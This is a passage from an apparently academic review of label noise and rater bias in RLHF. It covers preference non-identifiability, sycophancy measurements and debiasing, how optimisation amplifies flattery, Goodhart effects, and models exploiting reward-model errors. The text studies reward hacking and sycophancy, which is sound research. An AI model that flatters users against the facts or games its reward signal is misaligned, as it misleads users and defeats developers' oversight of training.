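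These figures use a different measure from the comparison of similar pairs. It is the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance expected among the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those she rated. A ratio well below 1 means she scores prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much her scores vary.

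But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for help stealing them will rightly have a high variance on privacy. One who gives both prompts 90 will look more consistent. The ratio may therefore partly measure how finely a rater distinguishes between prompts.

The scale's ceiling could also produce some of the correlation. Suppose a strict rater would like to score four prompts 110, 120, 130 and 140, and a lenient rater's scores are 40 points lower. The strict rater has to give 100 four times, while the lenient one gives 70, 80, 90 and 100. Their opinions are equally consistent, but only the lenient rater's recorded scores vary. Dividing by each rater's own overall variance corrects for some of this, but a strict rater who also gives harmless prompts low scores will still have a low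 ratio.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that, when they drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed if they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 changed if they drew only from the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the sum of these two counts would match the 18.6%, and dropping the less consistent raters would have changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would change under any split of the raters, and the appendix gives no figure for a random split.

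### Whether a richer noise model could absorb this

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that statisticians already have tools for such data. A reward model could, for example, include a parameter for each rater's severity or each item's difficulty. They agree that such models exist, but reply that the four types of response need different treatment. A score given without any attitude contains no information about the rater's values, while a preference made up on the spot contains some, as long as the wording stays the same. A single noise distribution with extra parameters would lose this distinction. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive judgements.

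This seems right as a criticism of models that treat all errors alike. But a statistician could assume that each rating comes from one of several processes, one of which ignores the content, and use repeated items to estimate how common each is. A severity parameter could account for a 13-point difference between raters. Deciding which raters to believe is harder. If the strict raters exaggerate harm, filtering out the permissive ones makes the verdicts worse. Consistency can't settle which raters are right, because a rater can apply a mistaken standard consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. That decision requires a view about which prompts are really harmful, and therefore about the true label.

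They also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. They didn't vary how raters were paid, so they can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from incentives. They report that it persists among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests that hurry doesn't fully explain it.

### Stress that raters share

Working conditions might also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change what raters reward, perhaps making them favour replies that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, which they present with five predictions and an audit plan, but they have no results yet.

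Their model lets an answer's score depend on the rater's state $s$, so that the recorded preference is an average over states:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}\right].$$

If raters' states vary independently and their effects are centred on a stable preference, they act like additional noise. For example, if A leads by 0.8 on average and a rater's state is equally likely to add 1.2 to this lead or subtract 1.2 from it, A wins 64% of comparisons instead of 69%. A is still preferred, but by a smaller margin. If instead stress always subtracts 1.2 and 70% of the labels come from stressed raters, A wins only 49%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct the result.

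Bias of this kind doesn't require raters to influence each other. But if they do share good and bad days, the developer also has less evidence than she thinks. When the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\kappa$, $n$ labels are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred labels are worth about 17, and no number of labels is worth more than 20.

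Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. The strain could carry over to comparison work if the same people do both jobs. Their proposed audit would look for the predicted style in publicly available models, but testing some of the predictions would require data that only the companies have.

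## Can the data show which preferences are biased?

Suppose that raters add 0.5 to an answer's score for every extra hundred words. If two answers are otherwise equal and one is 200 words longer, the longer one leads by one point and wins 73% of comparisons. The extra words may give readers details they need, or the raters may just like padding. Write $v$ for how much a hundred words really add to an answer's worth, and $b$ for how much the raters overrate them. The labels tell a developer only that

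$$v + b = 0.5.$$

If $v$ is 0.5, the raters are right and she should leave the scores unchanged. If $v$ is 0, she should subtract 0.5 per hundred words. Raters who skim might even underrate detail. For example, if $v$ is 0.7, then $b$ is −0.2, and she should add 0.2 per hundred words.

This can decide which answer comes out ahead. Suppose a chatbot gives the tenant a short answer, A, and another gives her an answer, B, that is 200 words longer. Apart from length, A is better by 0.8. Raters add a full point to B for its length, so B leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons in every row of this table:

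| Real value of 100 words ($v$) | Raters' bias ($b$) | A's true lead | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | B |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | A |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |

More comparisons of the same kind would measure the 0.5 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how to divide it. The developer could instead run an experiment, padding an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says and checking whether raters prefer the padded version. This would separate the effect of length from that of features that usually come with it, such as examples. If raters still added 0.5 per hundred words, it would be hard to believe that they were responding to detail.

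But calling their preference a bias assumes that repetition doesn't make an answer better. Most people would accept this, although an anxious tenant may be glad to read the notice period twice. The experiment shows which answers win approval, but the developer needs the assumption about repetition to judge whether those answers deserve it.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is $p(R)$. An observer sees the behaviour and wants to know $R$.

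Every reward function $R$ fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces exactly that behaviour. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that several absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Applied to a rater, these are:

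- She values nothing, and just happens to choose as she does.
- She values choosing exactly as she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she chooses, and gets every choice wrong.

The argument is that any explanation has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to such a description. We can also take any sensible explanation, reverse all the values and make the planner always aim at the worst outcome, and the result is about as simple as the original. So we can't even use simplicity to tell whether a rater who picks long answers likes length or hates it.

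Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which she can't get from observation alone. People often agree on when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

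It isn't clear how much this should worry a developer. She can safely assume that raters don't want the opposite of everything they choose, which rules out the mirror images. But every row of the table above describes a fairly sensible rater, so this assumption doesn't help her with the harder problem of choosing among plausible explanations of how length affects raters' choices.

Evidence about how people decide can narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think he probably has a weaker hand, given the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think he has a better hand because he is so confident. She would call in either case, but if we could see that her decision depended only on the cards, she would seem to want the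 money.

A developer could similarly record how long raters spend reading. A rater who picks the longer answer after two seconds can't be responding to its detail. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, inferring motives from such evidence also requires assumptions about what the steps in a person's thinking mean.

### Errors that depend on both the answer and the verdict

The usual assumption that raters are right more often than not also rules out the mirror images. Im and Grigas (2023) show in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that this assumption isn't enough if the flip rate depends on both the item and its true label. A taste for padding causes errors of this kind, because it leads raters to approve long answers that deserve rejection but not to reject long answers that deserve approval.

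Their proof uses two situations that produce the same labels. Suppose half of the raters approve of a long answer. It may deserve approval from 62.5% of them, but a fifth of those approvals become rejections because its length puts some raters off. Or it may deserve approval from only 37.5%, but a fifth of the rejections become approvals because some raters like padding. In both cases, recorded approval is 50% and no flip rate exceeds 20%.

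Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates for any item. Im and Grigas prove that, for any method that learns only from the flawed labels, there is a case in which its expected error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at least

$$\frac{\rho}{16},$$

however many labels it uses. If $\rho$ is 0.4, this is 2.5 percentage points. Having some items whose true label is certain, as Patrini and colleagues' estimate requires, doesn't help when the flip rate varies from item to item.

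Im and Grigas say that a developer needs either clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. For example, it would be enough to assume that, on each item, raters are equally likely to reverse either verdict. Menon and colleagues had already solved that case.

They also show that ordinary training on the flawed labels does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, because its extra error is at most $3\rho$. But this upper limit is 48 times the lower one, and when $\rho$ is 0.4 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

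Clean labels would settle the question about length only if someone knew which labels were clean. Im and Grigas mention a method in which human experts clean part of the data. If housing lawyers added only 0.1 per hundred words where ordinary raters add 0.5, a developer who trusted the lawyers would set $v$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.4. A would then be better than B by 0.6. She would be relying on the lawyers to be right about length as well as about the law.

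### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure which features of an answer raters approve of. They had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data, then used regression to predict which answer raters preferred. With the other features held fixed, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

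They also collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so an answer that agreed with the user didn't flatter them, and they couldn't look anything up. Their errors seem closer to those of the raters who misjudged the robot hand than to the tenant's.

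The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 did worse. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above an explained correction 45% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for explanation, which is often a good preference.

Agreement is often a good thing too, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction or resistance. They had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and score each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). They did this for three datasets:

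- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues drew on, in which crowd workers played the part of users.
- Chatbot Arena, an open site where users vote on answers to their own questions.
- Community Alignment, with raters from five countries.

The table gives the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

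| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Where the two answers differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

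Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The two datasets look much alike in the first row, and this difference appears only once someone has judged which claims are valid.

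They also warn that raters may reward "validation for the right reason" while the model learns to associate reward with agreement in general. This is a realistic version of the dataset where every label is correct and the better answer is also the more flattering one.

The validity judgements come from a language model. Its final verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items. They also matched the labels of five experts on 93% of another 99 items.

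### Changing one feature at a time

None of these studies could rule out that raters were responding to some unmeasured feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out with *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For length, they told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

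Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. When they reached a majority, they preferred the longer version about 34% of the time and the version with more jargon about 21% of the time. Four reward models gave the higher score to those versions 60% and 48% of the time, respectively. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often. Three general-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose the agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

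The result for length suggests that people don't like padding when it is the only difference between two answers. If they still preferred longer answers in ordinary data, the extra detail would be a likely reason. But these raters had to justify every choice in writing and were warned that careless work would be rejected, so raters in a hurry might choose differently.

The human judgements were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, but their measure counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. The figure implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a majority. Raters choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would have done so on about 14%. But random choices wouldn't have favoured the shorter answer two times out of three, so the overall preference is probably real,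 though the verdict on any one pair is weak evidence.

The reward models may have learned some of their preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon could be due to something that accompanies it, such as expertise. A reward model that learns to score jargon itself highly will then favour it even where it adds nothing.

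### Removing an unwanted preference

The simplest form of length control is to estimate how much length adds to the score and subtract it. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.5 per hundred words, which would change A's lead from −0.2 to 0.8. This gives the right winner if $v$ is below 0.4 and the wrong one if it is above. The standard here is her decision that length shouldn't count. If she thinks it should count for something, she has to supply $v$ herself.

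Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to retrain the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and added a new pair made up of the original winner and the rewritten answer, which was still marked as rejected. They added 1,000 such pairs for length and 500 for sycophancy. After retraining, the models chose answers with each unwanted feature less often, but their choices didn't always match people's more often.

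| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. For length, the models' preference for the longer version fell by about 15 points, which brought it closer to the human rate, but their choices still differed from people's on nearly as many pairs as before. This is possible because a model can prefer the longer version about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

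The design of the new pairs probably explains some of this. The unwanted feature always appears in the losing answer, which was already the worse one. With enough such pairs, the best fit gives the feature a negative weight, even if the feature doesn't affect quality. The size of that weight depends partly on how many pairs the researchers add. To keep lists from affecting a reward model's scores, they would also need pairs in which the better answer has a list.

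Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the results for lists and sycophancy as overcorrection, because the reward models initially favoured these features no more than people did. That is right if the human majority is the standard. But if people who choose the agreeable answer half the time are themselves too fond of agreement, a reward model that moves away from them may be improving. The researchers treat agreeableness as a fault when they build the training pairs but treat people's liking for it as correct when they score the results, so their experiment can't settle whether the change is an improvement.

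A *causal reward model* builds the correction into training. The aim is a score that depends on the features that make an answer good, and not on others that merely accompany them. One simple way to pursue this is to add a penalty such as

$$\bigl(r(x) - r(x')\bigr)^2,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are versions of an answer that differ only in a feature the developer has listed as irrelevant. If she lists length, training pushes the effect of length towards zero. If she lists clarity, it does the same to clarity. The method can estimate and remove the effect of a feature, but it takes the list from her.

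An automatic method for finding irrelevant features might also pick out real merits. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention an earlier method that removes "context-free artifacts", presumably features that win approval whatever the question was. Such a feature is no evidence that an answer addresses the question, but it may still be a merit, as correct spelling is.

### Where the standard comes from

Revel and colleagues show how much can depend on which features are listed as targets and which as spoilers. They chose helpfulness and harmlessness as targets and treated 17 other features as spoilers before looking at any scores. They then compared a reward model before and after training on 160,800 preference pairs. Harmless text scored 0.85 lower than harmful text before this training and 2.09 higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

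Their classification isn't entirely consistent. They count eloquence and positive sentiment as spoilers, but list both among the "desirable traits" when describing what the reward model learned to reward. Respect for privacy is also outside the two targets, although they plainly regard breaches of privacy as bad. If they moved one of these features to the other list, the regression would stay the same, but they would describe the result as a success instead of a bias.

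They also found that the trained reward model disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs. When GPT-4 had a preference, it agreed with the human labels on 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both before and after training, and on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both times. The human labels on the first group may be wrong, or the two models may share a bias. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot systematically identify spoilers and that using language models to assess other language models risks circularity.

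The studies take their standards from several places:

| Study | What counts as an error | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Revel and colleagues | Rewarding a spoiler | The researchers' list |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, in training | Preferring a listed feature | The researchers' list |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, in testing | Departing from the human majority | Three people judging carefully |
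| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Agreeing when a claim needs correction | Written rules, checked against researchers and experts |
| Sharma and colleagues | Preferring a persuasive falsehood | The facts |

For vagueness, the three careful judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise.

None of these standards relies on the fitting-attitude account. Sharma and colleagues made their preference model less sycophantic just by starting the conversation with a request for truthful answers. Such an instruction has limits, and a hypothetical judge who always prefers the truth did much better in their tests. But that judge has knowledge of the facts that the preference model lacks, and no theory of value supplies that knowledge.

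Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to the philosophers' language, because saying that a context calls for correction is nearly the same as saying that agreement isn't fitting. They apply the idea through written rules and worked examples, and don't need to explain what makes agreement fitting. Their rules work best for factual claims. They put claims based on faith or moral values in a separate category, where an expert can't simply look up whether the user is right.

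Researchers have a more exact standard for belief than for any other attitude. *BASIL* (2025) distinguishes two measures of sycophancy. The descriptive measure is how far a model's stated probabilities move when the prompt mentions the user's opinion, and the normative one is whether that move takes the model further from Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule determines how much a given piece of evidence should change a belief, but no comparable rule determines how much a clear layout should add to an answer's score.

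Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests avoiding the problem by asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. He argues that no amount of preference data can separate better answers from merely more agreeable ones, but that errors are discrete and people can check them. He offers no experiments. The proposal seems sensible for an error like a wrong notice period, which is wrong whoever reads it. It helps less with padding, because one rater may call B too long while another finds nothing wrong with it. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may be hard to assess this way.

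A developer still has to choose when her standards conflict. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, lists count as a fault, but their careful raters often liked lists. She could test whether tenants who read the version with a list are more likely to remember the notice period. If they are, and the answer is partly meant to help tenants remember it, she has a good reason to side with the raters.

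## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

The theory of label noise usually treats the labeled items as fixed, like handwritten digits, which stay the same however people label them. But a chatbot's developer uses the labels to change what the chatbot writes, and people then rate the new answers.

Suppose users wrongly rate 5% of plain answers and 40% of flattering ones. If a tenth of the chatbot's answers are flattering, 8.5% of all ratings are wrong. If training raises the share of flattering answers to 86%, 35% of ratings are wrong, even though users judge each kind of answer as they did before. A developer who measured the error rate only before training would greatly underestimate it afterwards.

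### From rater bias to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in human feedback can grow in this way. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects can show whether raters favour agreement.

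For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. The measure of bias is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds of that choice:

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that raters choose one answer over another equal the difference between the two answers' scores. So if raters' choices fit that model and the developer has enough labels, agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones by exactly $B$ on average. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, the gap is about 0.4, as in the earlier example where a compliment worth 1.2 outweighed a real difference of 0.8.

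Agreeing answers can score lower on average even if raters usually choose them. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and that the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so its average score is lower. The sign of the score difference can also change if raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is 0.32, but the fitted scores are 0.07 lower for agreeing answers. They prove that agreement still gets the higher average score if $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

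They suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find the agreeing answer more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. A rater who shares the mistake has a right-kind reason based on a false belief, like the raters who thought the robot hand was holding the ball. Both kinds of rater raise $B$ in the same way. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as the tenant does, but they don't test this.

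### From a reward gap to a flattering model

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This pressure, $b$, equals $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{br}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

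Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering and each scores 0.4 higher than the plain ones. The odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.4b}$.

| Pressure $b$ | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 10 | 55 | 86% |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. Four in ten would choose the plain answer, but at a pressure of 10 the model gives it only about one time in seven.

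Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $g$ be 1 for outputs that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 for all others. Training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(g,\, e^{br}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{br}\bigr]},$$

where the covariance and the average are both over the original model's outputs. The behaviour becomes more common if the outputs that show it tend to have high values of $e^{br}$. At low pressure, the change is approximately $b$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the score itself, so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average score. In the example, this approximation gives 13.6% flattering answers at a pressure of 1, close to the exact 14.2%.

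Ideal training of this kind makes the original model's existing behaviours more or less common but doesn't produce new ones. If only one answer in a million were flattering, a pressure of 10 would raise the number to about 55 in a million.

At high pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that 10% of outputs are agreeing answers, which all score 1, and the rest are corrections, of which 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreeing answers score higher on average, and at a pressure of 0.5 their share rises to 14%. At a pressure of 2 it falls below 1%, because the corrections that score 5 now make up almost all outputs.

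A developer can also apply pressure without any training, by generating $N$ answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-N* selection. If $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the frequency of a behaviour changes by

$$N \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(g,\, U^{N-1}\bigr).$$

Only the ranking of the answers matters here. In the first example, every flattering answer outscores every plain one, so the user sees a flattering answer whenever the batch contains at least one. That happens 34% of the time with four answers, 65% with ten and 81% with sixteen. The result would be the same if the gap were 0.04 instead of 0.4, so even a slight bias can have a large effect on selection.

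### A test with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers using public reward models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

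Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there. In best-of-N selection with a different language model, agreement became more common as $N$ grew on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as expected. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

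The selection test is less demanding than it looks because the same reward model divided the prompts and picked the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions also appears in answers that a model writes without them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have affected tone, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging or assertive writing. One of their sample prompts asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which doesn't seem to involve a false belief that the chatbot should correct. The experiment also starts with reward models that are already trained, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap came from raters.

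They propose a correction that subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The right amount is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{br}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. (If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, no correction is necessary.) In the flattery example this gives 0.4 at any pressure, which returns flattering answers to 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that no smaller change to the trained model's behaviour would stop agreement from increasing. But it accepts however much sycophancy the model had at the start.

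To apply the correction, a developer must know which of her users' beliefs are false. She also needs a reliable detector of agreement, including implicit agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction. They cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they leave open how much their version would preserve the other benefits of training.

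### Fresh noise and fixed scoring errors

Flattery is an error that favours one kind of answer. Even an error unrelated to quality can do harm during training, depending on whether the error is new each time.

Experiments on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* provide a clean test. In this method a program scores each answer, for example by comparing it with the known result of a sum. Suppose the program accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, at random each time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the average reward as

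$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with flipped labels, error rates of 20% shrink the difference between right and wrong answers to 60% of its size but don't reverse it. No way of writing an answer attracts more than its share of lucky errors, so there is nothing for the model to exploit.

Fresh noise can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered one model's score on a mathematics test from 76% to 72%, but that another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the developer limits training time or penalises departures from the original model.

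Once the developer has fitted a reward model, it gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors usually repeat. If a few careless raters happened to approve answers containing the word "typically", the reward model may keep overrating that word. The error began as random label noise, and more labels would have reduced it, but generating more answers won't. A model trained to get high scores can learn to use "typically" wherever it fits.

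Such errors needn't be disastrous. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers whose merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With perfect scores, she would expect an answer about 3.2 above average. If each score also contains a fixed error that is unrelated to merit and varies just as much, the winner will score about 4.6 above average but be only about 2.3 better than average. Half of its apparent lead is error, but it is still a good answer. If she picks from a million answers, the winner will be about 3.4 better than average, so selecting from more answers still helps, though less than it would with perfect scores.

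### When extreme errors take over

This reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's real value and $X$ is the error. They call the error *light-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as the size grows, and *heavy-tailed* if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

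If value and error follow the same bell curve, a score of 10 is most likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5. But if values follow a bell curve and errors are heavy-tailed, a score that high almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of answers scoring above a cut-off returns to the original model's average as the cut-off rises.

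A penalty for moving away from the original model may not help. Developers usually base it on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that one in a million answers is scored 10,000 points too high, and that training makes these answers a thousand times more common. The average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, because 999 in 1,000 answers are still ordinary. Raising the share of flattering answers from 10% to 14% would produce a larger KL divergence, about 0.008. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful.

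Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They couldn't rule out heavy tails because they hadn't searched every possible text.

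A footnote in the paper matters more for the distinction between noise and bias. Suppose that merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within 1 of the average get a scoring error with a standard deviation of 2, equally likely to help or hurt, while all other answers get perfectly accurate scores. The error is zero on average at every level of merit, so it doesn't favour good answers or bad ones. But a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. However high the cut-off, the average merit of the selected answers stays below 1, whereas with perfect scores it would rise without limit. (The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it works out as 1.)

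Under Menon and colleagues' theorem, errors that favour neither side don't change the verdict on each item. But when such errors in scoring are fixed, they can still make the highest-scoring item a bad choice, and a developer who checked only for bias would miss them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak effect, in which pursuing the score further is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Which one occurs depends on the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which real value has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. They report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when value and error are both light-tailed,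 but they give a heavy-tailed example in which pursuing the score too far does harm.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Developers often find that training against a reward model improves quality at first and later reduces it, a problem called *overoptimisation*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what the developer wanted.

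The flattery example shows the pattern if we add some careless answers. Suppose half of the original answers are careless, 45% are plain and 5% are flattering. Careless answers are 3 lower than plain ones in both score and merit. Flattering answers score 0.4 higher than plain ones, but their merit is 0.8 lower.

| Pressure $b$ | Average score | Average merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.48 | −1.54 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
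| 2 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.34 | −0.69 |

At first, training mostly removes careless answers, which the reward model correctly penalizes. Once few of them remain, it mostly replaces plain answers with flattering ones. The score keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop. Even at a pressure of 10, the model is better than it was before training, so users might be slow to object.

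Kwa and colleagues think that real overoptimisation probably has a similar cause. The reward models they examined seem to have light-tailed errors, which wouldn't produce a decline if they were independent of value. They therefore suspect that the features that earn undeserved scores also tend to make answers worse.

### Errors that a model learns to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested which scoring errors a model can exploit. The researchers trained language models on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", which a program can always calculate correctly, and then introduced errors into the scoring.

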